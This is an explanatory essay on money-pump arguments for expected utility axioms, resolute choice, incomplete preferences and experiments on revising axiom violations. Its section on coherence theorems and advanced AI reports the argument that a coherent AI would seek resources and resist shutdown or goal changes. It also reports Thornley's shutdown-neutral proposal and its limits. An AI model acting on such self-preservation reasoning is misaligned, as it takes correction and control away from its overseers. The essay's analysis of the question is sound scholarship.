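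Few people will ever meet such a dean, but the pump is meant to test someone's preferences, not to predict his losses. Gustafsson thinks the rarity of such deans is irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations he happens to face.

### Paying to lose a choice

A similar scheme works on an Allais chooser who follows Buchak's rule with the risk function and utilities that led her to refuse free information. If her ticket is numbered 1 to 89, she gets $1 million. Otherwise she chooses between $1 million and Gamble, the 10/11 chance of $5 million.

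The plan to take the million amounts to Sure, and the plan to gamble amounts to Mixed. Before the draw, she prefers the first plan, which she values at 1, to the second, which she values at 0.9901. But if she reaches the choice, she prefers Gamble, which she values at about 1.65, to the million, which she values at 1.

Suppose that before the draw someone offers to remove the choice, so that every ticket pays her $1 million, for a fee that would lower her utility by 0.005 units. Her response depends on how she treats her later preferences. A naive chooser picks the best plan without asking whether she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and considers only the results she will actually reach. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and keeps to it.

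| | Before the draw | If the ticket is 90–100 | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | Refuses to pay, planning to take the million | Gambles | The same chances as Mixed |
| **Sophisticated** | Pays, because she foresees that she would gamble | Has no choice left | $1 million less the fee |
| **Resolute** | Refuses to pay, planning to take the million | Takes the million | $1 million |

The sophisticated chooser pays because 0.995 is greater than 0.9901. But she would have been better off on every ticket if she had kept the choice and taken the million. Gustafsson's money pump for independence has this structure.

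The naive chooser ends up with chances she ranked lower at the start, but she hasn't suffered a sure loss, since she may win $5 million. A different series of offers would guarantee one. Suppose she starts with Mixed and doesn't know that she will change her mind. She pays a fee to exchange it for Sure. If her ticket is between 90 and 100, she pays again to exchange the million for Gamble. Whatever her ticket, she ends up with what Mixed would have given her, less the fees she paid.

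An expected utility maximiser avoids both losses. For her, the difference in expected utility between the two plans before the draw is always 0.11 times the difference between the two options after it. With these utilities, gambling is better by 0.82 at the later choice and by 0.09 beforehand, so she never wants to stop herself from gambling.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay that defends deviation, claims that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because they never make a plan that they will abandon. The essay concedes that their plans may be dominated, meaning that another plan would have been better in some way and worse in none. In this example the better plan was available for free, so the essay concedes what the critics set out to show.

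The Allais chooser approves of the attitude to risk that will make her gamble, whereas a smoker who pays to have his cigarettes locked away usually thinks that something is wrong with his craving. This difference weakens the comparison a defender might make between her fee and the smoker's payment. Gustafsson accepts that paying the fee is sensible given preferences like hers, but he objects to those preferences.

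He has another pump that also works on Ellsberg's bettor. A fair coin decides whether the Allais chooser holds Eleven (heads) or Mixed (tails). After the toss she can pay a small fee to exchange Eleven for Ten, or Mixed for Sure, and she would do so in either case. But before the toss, she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, whether or not she will make the exchange. She can foresee that she will pay for an exchange that leaves her overall chances unchanged, so she pays a slightly smaller fee in advance to avoid the offers. With Ellsberg's urn, the coin decides between "red or yellow" and Black. The bettor pays to exchange "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", or Black for Red, although her overall chance of winning is 50% with or without the exchange.

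### Whether only the future matters

Since the resolute chooser keeps the million and pays nothing, much depends on whether a rational agent can be resolute. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, rules this out with two conditions on how an agent behaves in a series of choices and chance events:

1. The results she chooses depend only on which results are available, and not on the order in which the choices and chance events come.
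2. In any later part of the series, she does what she would do if that part were the whole problem.

Hammond proves that anyone who meets both conditions satisfies independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. If she also meets a continuity condition, she maximises expected utility.

The Allais choices illustrate the argument. An agent could choose between Sure and Mixed before the draw, or wait and choose between the million and Gamble if her ticket is between 90 and 100. Both ways offer the same results, so by the first condition she should choose the same ones. By the second condition, she should treat the later choice as a plain choice between the million and Gamble. So she should take Sure only if she would take the million over Gamble. The choice between Eleven and Ten leads to the same later choice, and differs only in that tickets 1–89 pay nothing. She should therefore take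 Ten only if she would take Gamble over the million, so she can't prefer both Sure and Ten.

A sophisticated Allais chooser violates the first condition, because she gets Sure if she can choose before the draw and Mixed if she has to wait. A resolute chooser violates the second. Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book, held that a rational agent may do this. A resolute chooser compares complete plans at the start, adopts the best one and carries it out without comparing the remaining options again at each step. She takes the million because that is part of the plan, even though Gamble now looks better to her.

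Mark Machina gave a different reply in 1989, using the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. Suppose Abbie wins the toss. Ben points out that his mother preferred a toss to giving Abbie the treat directly, so she ought to toss again. She answers that he has had his chance. Machina thinks that an agent who breaks independence should likewise take account of risks she has already run. On his view, an Allais chooser who reaches the later choice still counts tickets 1–89, so taking the million amounts to choosing Sure, and gambling amounts to choosing Mixed. Since she prefers Sure to Mixed, she prefers the million and doesn't need to act against her preference.

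This is easier to accept for the mother than for the Allais chooser, because Ben really did have a chance and his mother cares about being fair to him. Suppose two people follow Buchak's rule with the same r and utilities, and both now face the choice between the million and Gamble. Tickets 1–89 would have paid one of them $1 million and the other nothing. On Machina's account, the first should take the million, to complete Sure, and the second should gamble, to complete Ten. They have the same values and possible futures, and differ only in what they would have won on tickets that did not come up. Someone who cares only about what she ends up with will find it hard to see why that should matter to her now.

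Gustafsson considers six ways of being resolute and rejects them all. If the Allais chooser takes the million while still preferring Gamble, she acts against a preference that already includes everything she cares about. If adopting the plan changes her preference, she escapes the pump only by giving up the preference it was meant to discredit. If the plan makes her unable to gamble, it is another way of removing the choice, and the original problem didn't let her do that for free. She might also care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson compares this to caring about a sunk cost, because the chooser's reasons for making the plan no longer apply.

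Gustafsson's first objection is the one Ann faced when deciding whether to return Ben's help with the harvest. McClennen's defenders can answer that the Allais chooser wanted a particular spread of results across all 100 tickets, and that she gets it by taking the million. Gustafsson would reply that by the time she chooses, she can no longer affect what happens on tickets 1–89.

The disagreement is about what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that only what an agent can still reach affects which options are rational for her. His pumps assume this principle, and an Allais chooser may think that it assumes too much, since she already denies that a part shared by two options is irrelevant to the choice between them. But she need not deny separability. Before the draw, she has a reason to consider tickets 1–89 because they may still come up, and she loses that reason once they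 are ruled out. If she accepts separability and keeps her Allais preferences, she will pay the fee. The pump shows that she has to give up either separability or those preferences, but it doesn't show which.

*On The Independence Axiom* offers another example of a resolute deviator, an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth, but the example is not a good one. When each bet multiplies her wealth, she maximises its expected logarithm. Her preferences over levels of wealth then satisfy independence, so she needs no resolve to keep to her plans. Her rule does change when gains add up instead of multiplying, as the essay says, but she is then responding to a different kind of investment.

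### Pumps for the other axioms

Gustafsson tries to defend every axiom of expected utility theory in this way. The arguments for every axiom except continuity directly assume separability. All the arguments except the one for completeness assume that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another would pay some small amount to get it instead. Most of the arguments also need further assumptions.

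| Axiom | Further assumptions |
|---|---|
| **No cycles** | None of substance |
| **Completeness** | An agent should avoid a step that might leave her worse off and can't leave her better off, and if making one of two incomparable options slightly worse doesn't settle the comparison, the same is true of the other |
| **Transitivity** | Completeness, and either that a small cost breaks any tie or that a gamble is better if it is better in one event and no worse in the others |
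| **Independence, weak form** | None of substance |
| **Independence, full form** | Completeness, transitivity, and that worsening one prize makes a lottery worse |
| **Continuity** | All the other axioms, and that it is irrational to pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in probability |

Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the scholar's case is not enough to establish transitivity, because preferences can be intransitive without forming a strict cycle. Someone who cares only about how her coffee tastes may prefer three lumps of sugar to one, but be indifferent between one and two, and between two and three, because she can't taste those differences. We can turn her preferences into a strict cycle by charging her nothing for one lump, a penny for two and two pence for three. She then prefers one lump to two and two to three, because the cheaper cup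 tastes the same, but she still prefers three to one if the difference in taste is worth more than two pence to her.

She could object that a penny doesn't break her ties. Gustafsson also has a method that leaves the prices alone and uses three gambles on which of three events occurs:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First gamble** | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| **Second gamble** | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
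| **Third gamble** | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

The first gamble is better than the second in event 3 and equally good in the other two events. In the same way, the second is better than the third, and the third is better than the first. Her preferences now form a strict cycle, and the dean's method works on her.

The weak form of independence forbids only a strict reversal, such as preferring Gamble to the million but Sure to Mixed. The representation theorem needs a stronger form, which also forbids preferring one prize to another while being indifferent between two lotteries that differ only in which of those prizes they contain. Gustafsson makes the better prize slightly worse, so that an agent with such preferences still prefers it on its own but now prefers the lottery containing the other prize. This is a strict reversal, so the earlier pump applies.

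The money pump against the Allais chooser doesn't assume completeness, because her preference reversal is already strict. So she can't escape it by showing that a rational agent may be unable to compare some options.

Gustafsson admits that his argument for continuity is only "almost" a money pump. Someone who would not accept any risk of death for a second candy bar will pay a fixed sum to remove any risk of death, however small. An exploiter can therefore take her money at almost no risk to himself. But she gets the lower chance of death she wanted, so she hasn't paid for something she could have had for free.

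Even people with ordinary preferences can do badly if a series of offers never ends. Suppose each exchange adds some money and the agent can stop whenever she likes, but if she accepts every offer, she has to give it all back and pay a penalty. There is no best place to stop, so she misses a gain whatever she does. Gustafsson argues that foresight still keeps her from paying the penalty, and that in a money pump only exploitation should count as a sign of irrationality. This limits what money pumps can show, because a missed gain is not always evidence of a defect.

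### Incomplete preferences

The graduate in the earlier example could exchange A+ (the research post with the better laboratory) for B (the doctor's post), and then exchange B for A (the research post without the better laboratory). Neither exchange goes against her preferences, but together they leave her with A when she could have kept A+.

Unlike the scholar, she isn't forced to lose. She may keep B, and then the exploiter has only swapped one post for another. Gustafsson also thinks she should refuse the first exchange, because it might leave her with A and can't lead to anything she prefers to A+. He then uses this caution against her. Suppose she still holds A+ and knows that she will get up to four offers:

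1. She can pay $100 to end the offers.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $200 to end them.
3. If she refuses again, she can exchange A+ for B.
4. If she refuses that too, she can exchange A+ for B with a slightly lower salary.

The sums are too small to settle how the two careers compare. At the fourth offer she might choose either option. Refusing the third might therefore leave her with the lower-paid version of B, and can't lead to anything she prefers to B, so she would accept B. At the second offer she would then choose between A+ with $200 less and B, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks costing her $200 instead of $100, and can't lead to anything she prefers, so she pays $100. She could have kept A+ for free by refusing all four.

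In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy for avoiding these losses. The graduate can refuse ever to take an option worse than one she has already turned down. In the first series, she doesn't take A once she has given up A+. In the second, she can safely refuse the first offer. Having refused to pay $100, she won't pay $200, and if she turns down B, she won't take it with a lower salary. She ends up with A+ or B and pays nothing.

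If the graduate's strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming, this policy never requires her to act against a preference. Suppose the policy rules out X because she turned down something better, W, and the only other option, Y, is worse than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than W. She would then have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than W, and would have taken W.

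Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, on which an agent keeps to her plan unless she prefers to abandon it. He accepts that she may follow this policy but doesn't think she would be irrational if she didn't. At the fourth offer B is no longer available, so having turned it down gives her no reason to reject the lower-paid version. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson's agents seem to have no memory. They can remember what they turned down, but separability prevents them from treating it as a reason.

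Gustafsson's argument requires the graduate to be cautious even if she is certain that she will follow the policy. This is hard to accept, because if she knows she will never exchange B for A, she risks nothing by exchanging A+ for B. The graduate also only has to choose between options neither of which she prefers, whereas a resolute Allais chooser has to take an option she disprefers. The money-pump argument for completeness is therefore weaker than the one against the Allais chooser. This also weakens the money-pump arguments for transitivity and for the full form of independence, since they assume completeness.

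### Coherence theorems and advanced AI

Some researchers have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, describes a "large family of coherence theorems". These are supposed to show that an agent follows a dominated strategy unless we can view it as maximising expected utility. In one of his examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges would justify all her trades.

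Writers on AI safety combined this claim with the premise that a sufficiently advanced system would not follow dominated strategies, and concluded that it would maximise expected utility. They often added that such a system would probably seek resources and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. The argument seemed to let them predict dangerous behaviour without assuming anything about how the system was built.

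Thornley replied in 2023 that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms to a utility function, and none of them involves dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they don't show that her preferences must satisfy the axioms. According to the complete class theorem, a policy for choosing actions after making observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences over results are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to derive the axioms from the avoidance of loss, but they rely on disputable premises, such as separability.

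Critics answered that every theorem has assumptions and that a short summary needn't list them all. The disagreement is partly about what "coherence theorem" means. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) counts representation theorems as coherence theorems if the term covers any result that connects rationality axioms with expected utility. But whatever they are called, none of these theorems shows that an agent with incomplete preferences must follow a dominated strategy.

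In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell try to fill this gap. They imagine sharing a pizza and changing its topping only when both prefer the new one.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **John's utility** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **David's utility** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

As a pair, John and David have incomplete preferences. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could do better by agreeing to waive these vetoes sometimes. Suppose this turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. They then have ten more pepperoni pizzas, ten fewer mushroom and the same number of anchovy, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell propose choosing at random which veto to waive, with probabilities that keep the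 expected number of anchovy pizzas unchanged. They conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

Thornley answered in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that John and David lose out only because they judge each exchange as if it were the last. He proposed that agents with several utility functions should reject any series of exchanges if another available series is at least as good on every function and better on at least one, and choose freely among the rest. If John and David follow this rule and know that they can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they will not stay with mushroom. They don't need complete preferences to do this. If they can't foresee the later exchange, they won't know that they missed anything, so they have no incentive to change.

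Wentworth and Lorell's argument may still apply when a far-sighted designer, or a training process, shapes a short-sighted system. Thornley accepts that the designer might then do better by completing the system's preferences, but only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose the system picks A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time, picking B would lead to an offer of A+, so the system misses an improvement if it picks A. The other half, picking A would lead to an offer of an improved B, so it misses an improvement if it picks B. The probability of a miss is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first case is 60% likely, the designer can reduce the chance of a miss to 40% by making the system always pick B. Wentworth and Lorell warn that their argument may fail if the two parties have different beliefs about future offers, and that the value of a topping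 can change with new information.

The dispute matters for safety because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build systems that allow people to shut them down. If a system has no preference between staying on and being shut down, even when one becomes slightly more attractive, it has no reason to use resources to influence which happens. One commenter objected that under Thornley's rule each choice restricts later ones, so the system would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley replied that this might take a very long time or never happen. But he conceded that the system might not object to someone filling in its missing preferences, since the new preferences need not lead to any choice that it now disprefers. He called this a "serious limitation" of his proposal.

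## Whether people who understand the axioms still break them

Someone with Allais preferences may know that they would lead her to pay to give up a choice, and still keep them. By Gilboa's test, her choices are rational for her if she stands by them after hearing the reasoning against them explained. Several of the colleagues Ellsberg questioned passed this test.

Gilboa proposed the test because experiments had found people breaking every classical axiom. Theorists could respond by changing the theory to fit what people do, or by teaching people the theory. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) explains how the test helps to decide between these responses. If people revise their choices once they see what an axiom requires, theorists can keep the theory and teach it. If people persist, expected utility theory may be the wrong standard for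 them.

### Arguing with people about their choices

Experimenters ran tests of this kind long before Gilboa described his. In 1968 MacCrimmon talked to people about the axioms they had broken and let them choose again. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published the best-known study in 1974. Their 29 subjects made hypothetical choices like Allais's, read an argument against whatever they had chosen, and chose again. The most common response was still to break the sure-thing principle. Some experiments of the 1970s also asked people for their reasons. Mongin considers the experiments of that decade a forgotten method that decision theorists could take up again.

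In 2024, Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's experiment with 147 subjects and real money. The subjects made 30 choices, including a pair with the structure of Allais's. They saw the lotteries in this pair as strips of 100 numbered tickets, and in each of the two choices, both lotteries paid the same on tickets 26–100. Subjects who broke the sure-thing principle then read an argument for obeying it, while those who obeyed it read an argument for Allais's pattern. Everyone then made both choices again.

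| | Obeyed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Obeyed it at first (87 people)** | 54 | 33 |
| **Broke it at first (60 people)** | 32 | 28 |

About 41% of the subjects broke the principle each time. At first, they followed Allais's pattern about as often as the opposite pattern. After the arguments, 50 followed Allais's pattern and only 11 followed the opposite one. Humphrey and Kruse conclude that it can be reasonable to violate the principle.

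Their results favour Savage more than this suggests. Of the 60 people who read the argument for the principle, 53% switched to obeying it. Of the 87 who read Allais's argument, 36% switched to his pattern. The total stayed the same only because more people read Allais's argument. The opposite pattern became rare, which isn't surprising because nobody read a defence of it. Among the people who had followed Allais's pattern from the start, 17 kept to it and 16 switched to obeying the principle, so Savage's argument convinced about half of the people it is aimed at. According to Herweg and colleagues, a 2025 study by Humphrey and Kruse also found that people often keep their violations.

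### Accepting a rule before making the choices

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a result more favourable to the axioms. They first asked 110 subjects, mostly students, which rules they would allow to choose for them. For example, if a subject accepted transitivity and picked A over B and B over C, the rule would pick A over C for her. If she declined the rule, she would make that choice herself. Six of the rules were axioms and six were controls that reversed them, so the control for transitivity would pick C over A. On average, about 85% of subjects accepted a given axiom and about 11% accepted a given control.

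The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each subject every conflict between her choices and a rule she had accepted. She could change her choices, give up the rule, or leave the conflict as it was. Any decision at any stage could determine her payment, so she had a reason to take each one seriously.

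Accepting an axiom did not help people follow it. People broke axioms they had accepted 30% of the time and axioms they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The table lists the main ways people dealt with conflicts. Its last two rows come from a separate online experiment with 500 people that focused on independence.

| Rule accepted and then broken | Conflicts | Left as they were | Gave up the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule |
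|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All six axioms** | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| **Independence** | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| **Branch independence** | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| **All six control rules** | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| **Independence, online** | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| **Reverse of independence, online** | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they sided with the axiom 79% of the time, compared with 36% for a control rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

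Branch independence is the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for lotteries, so the Allais choices break it. Among people who had accepted this axiom but broken it, just over half changed their choices to fit it, and nobody gave it up. Savage would have hoped for this result, but it rests on only 22 conflicts between the axiom and people's choices.

The online results are much less encouraging for him. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and they changed them to fit its reverse just as often. Under the reversed rule, someone who prefers A to B should choose the mixture that contains B. It is hard to think of a good reason to follow this rule, so people who changed their choices to fit it were probably confused or deferring to a rule they had already accepted. Confusion or deference could also explain the changes that fit independence.

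### Whose violations count

Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a chance to revise only to people who had accepted an axiom and then broken it. The table therefore leaves out the clearest example of a deliberate deviator, someone who declines the independence axiom, violates it and is happy with her choice. Humphrey and Kruse made this objection in 2025, and Herweg and colleagues designed an experiment to address it.

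The 237 subjects considered four axioms: transitivity, branch independence, stochastic dominance and a rule that lotteries with the same chances of the same prizes are interchangeable. Under stochastic dominance, which Allais included in his definition of rationality, a lottery is better if it improves the chances of good prizes. At the end, subjects reviewed all their relevant choices, including those that broke no axiom they had accepted.

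Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person accepts the axiom in the end and revises her choices to obey it. They call it intentional if she rejects the axiom in the end and still breaks it. The study covered 237 people and four axioms, which gave 948 cases. In 561 of them the person never broke the axiom, and in 147 her behaviour had no clear interpretation. About 70% of the remaining 240 violations were intentional, including 91% of those that broke branch independence.

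The results are less decisive when counted by person. Of the 237 people, 26 never broke an axiom, 26 broke axioms only by mistake, and 55 broke them only on purpose. The other 130 fit none of these descriptions, often because they did something hard to interpret for at least one axiom, such as ending up accepting it while their final choices still violated it.

Herweg and colleagues recalculated the share of intentional violations after excluding everyone who had declined the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done. The share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. For branch independence it fell from 91% to 63%, and for stochastic dominance from 45% to 13%. Much of the disagreement between the two experiments therefore comes from whether they counted these people.

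Herweg and colleagues seem right to include people who reject an axiom from the outset, since the dispute is about whether someone may reasonably do that. But their categories are also biased, toward classifying violations as intentional. A subject who declines an axiom, breaks it and then clicks through the final stage without changing anything counts as an intentional deviator. She has to change at least one choice to count as having made a mistake. In about 90% of cases people kept their first opinion of the axiom, so some of the apparent intention may be inertia. Herweg and colleagues answer that 29% of the intentional violations came with a change of mind about the axiom, compared with 3% of the mistakes. This suggests that some people reconsidered the axiom and rejected it, though most of the intentional violators had declined it from the beginning.

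### Absurd rules and different displays

Herweg and colleagues also suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's control rules had made the axioms look good by comparison. They left such rules out, and only 40% of their subjects accepted branch independence, compared with 82% in the earlier experiment. For stochastic dominance, the figures were 83% and 90%. But they also changed the explanations and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, so the missing control rules may not account for the whole drop. The control rules were still useful, because without them we wouldn't know that people online revise their choices as readily to follow the reverse of independence as to follow independence itself.

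The way lotteries appear on the screen can also affect whether people break an axiom. Herweg and colleagues lined up the prizes of two lotteries so that subjects could see what each would pay on the same draw. One pair looked like this:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First lottery** | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| **Second lottery** | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

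Both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30. The first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so stochastic dominance favours the first. But in the last column, someone who takes the first lottery gets nothing when the second would have paid her €30. If she wants to avoid that regret, she has a reason to take the second.

With prizes lined up like this, 52% of subjects broke stochastic dominance at least once. Another 112 subjects saw each lottery as a plain list of prizes and chances, and none of them broke it. The list makes it obvious which lottery is better, but it also hides what the other would have paid on the same draw, so we can't tell whether people broke the axiom because they feared regret or hadn't noticed that one lottery was better. For the other axioms, the share of violations that were intentional was about the same with either display. For branch independence, it was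 87% with the plain list.

The Allais choices depend on how the options are laid out. *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* reports that the pattern disappears when the display splits up the outcomes, for instance by listing a sure million as an 89%, a 10% and a 1% chance of a million. It disappeared even with probabilities that didn't make the part shared by both options more noticeable. Savage's table of tickets splits the outcomes in the same way, so someone who changes her mind after seeing it may be reacting to the layout and not to his argument. The layout could also be why Humphrey and Kruse's subjects, who saw strips of tickets, showed no tendency towards Allais's pattern until they read a defence of it.

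### Axioms that are hard to follow

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, testing for each axiom whether people were more likely to revise their choices to fit it than to fit its reverse. They found a clear difference for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the rule linking choices from larger and smaller sets, which Sen's polite cake-eater breaks.

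Bayle and colleagues think difficulty may be the explanation. Both axioms concern simple lotteries, whereas independence, branch independence and stochastic dominance, as Nielsen and Rehbeck presented them, involve mixtures. A person may not see that she has broken a rule about mixtures even when the rule and her choices are side by side on the screen.

For some axioms, the lack of a difference means little because there were so few conflicts to compare. People changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with the rule that one should make the same choice every time, which is as high a rate as for any axiom. But hardly anyone had accepted the reverse of that rule, so there were only seven conflicts to compare with. There were only eight such conflicts for branch independence. The result for independence is firmer because the online experiment produced hundreds of conflicts with the axiom and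 hundreds with its reverse.

Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 451 people on the rule about larger and smaller sets. 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its reverse, so at least 29% accepted both, although the two contradict each other. People who had accepted and broken the rule corrected an average of only 21% of their violations, even though the rule is simple. The average for the reverse was 7%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

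They conclude that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the axiom than as mistakes. This doesn't fit well with their own explanation. If people can't see that they have broken independence, they aren't rejecting it when they fail to correct themselves.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried to make the axioms easier to understand. They divided independence into six simpler principles and used only probabilities of 25% and 50%. They gave 596 students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and 237 of them repeated the procedure two to four weeks later. The researchers showed a student two versions of what the theory treats as the same choice, rather than presenting an axiom. If her answers differed, they asked whether the difference made sense and let her change either or both answers.

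When their first answers were inconsistent, students who took part in both sessions revised them 46% of the time. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues also asked about answers that already agreed, and students changed those only 2% of the time. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22% of the possible cases to 8%, and cyclic preferences from 38% to 5%.

The check shows that students weren't changing answers at random. It doesn't rule out a wish to please the experimenters, since a student who thought they wanted consistency would also correct her inconsistent answers and leave the others alone. However, such a student should have become more consistent on all six principles, and students didn't improve on one of them. Benjamin and colleagues call this principle "Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals". It concerns whether people judge a prospect by comparing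 it with what might have happened instead, as an Allais chooser does if she minds having passed up a sure million. Perhaps people who correct other inconsistencies still make this comparison because they find the comparison reasonable.

### Misunderstanding, deference and reasons

Gilboa's test works only if the person has understood the explanation. Humphrey and Kruse point out that someone who keeps her Allais choices because she couldn't follow the argument for the sure-thing principle would count as rational. Someone who keeps them because she is tired could count as rational too. When Nielsen and Rehbeck charged subjects $1 to decline a rule, more people accepted rules and so had more conflicts. Subjects left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last.

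Revision can be just as misleading, because a person may change her choice out of respect for a rule or for the experimenter. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online subjects a test of whether they stop to check an answer that seems obvious. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and gave up the axiom in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for people with above-average scores. If careful thought led people to independence, the higher scorers should have chosen it more often. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the people who gave up the axiom also took longer to respond, which could mean they were thinking harder or were confused.

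The test does not classify people who left a conflict unresolved, accepting an axiom while standing by choices that break it. Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler have argued that this can be a natural position. Someone may value a rule and still make an exception to it, just as a person who believes in keeping promises may break one. But the representation theorem requires its axioms to hold in every case, so a person who makes exceptions to an axiom has not accepted it in the sense the theorem needs.

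Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that if a client wants her choices to satisfy independence, a financial adviser might make her better off by giving her something she wouldn't have picked herself. The adviser would need much better evidence of what she wants than her acceptance of an abstract rule, since so many people also accepted the reverse of a rule.

Even if an experimenter could be sure that everyone understood and nobody was deferring, the results would show only which axioms people endorse on reflection. The psychologist Jonathan Baron thinks that philosophical debate alone should settle what is rational, because a standard that changes to fit people's behaviour can't be used to find their errors. Savage's comparison of the sure-thing principle to a law of logic also implies that behaviour can't settle what is rational, just as a student who repeats an arithmetic mistake after hearing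 the explanation hasn't shown that the mistake is reasonable.

But Savage and Friedman also defended the axioms by appealing to their readers' agreement. Anyone who argues this way treats people's considered reactions as evidence, and so has to count the reactions of readers who disagree. Easwaran's derivation from dominance and trade-offs doesn't depend on how many people agree with it. Someone who rejects it has to say which step is wrong, and an experiment that records only whether she changed her choice doesn't show whether she has a good answer.
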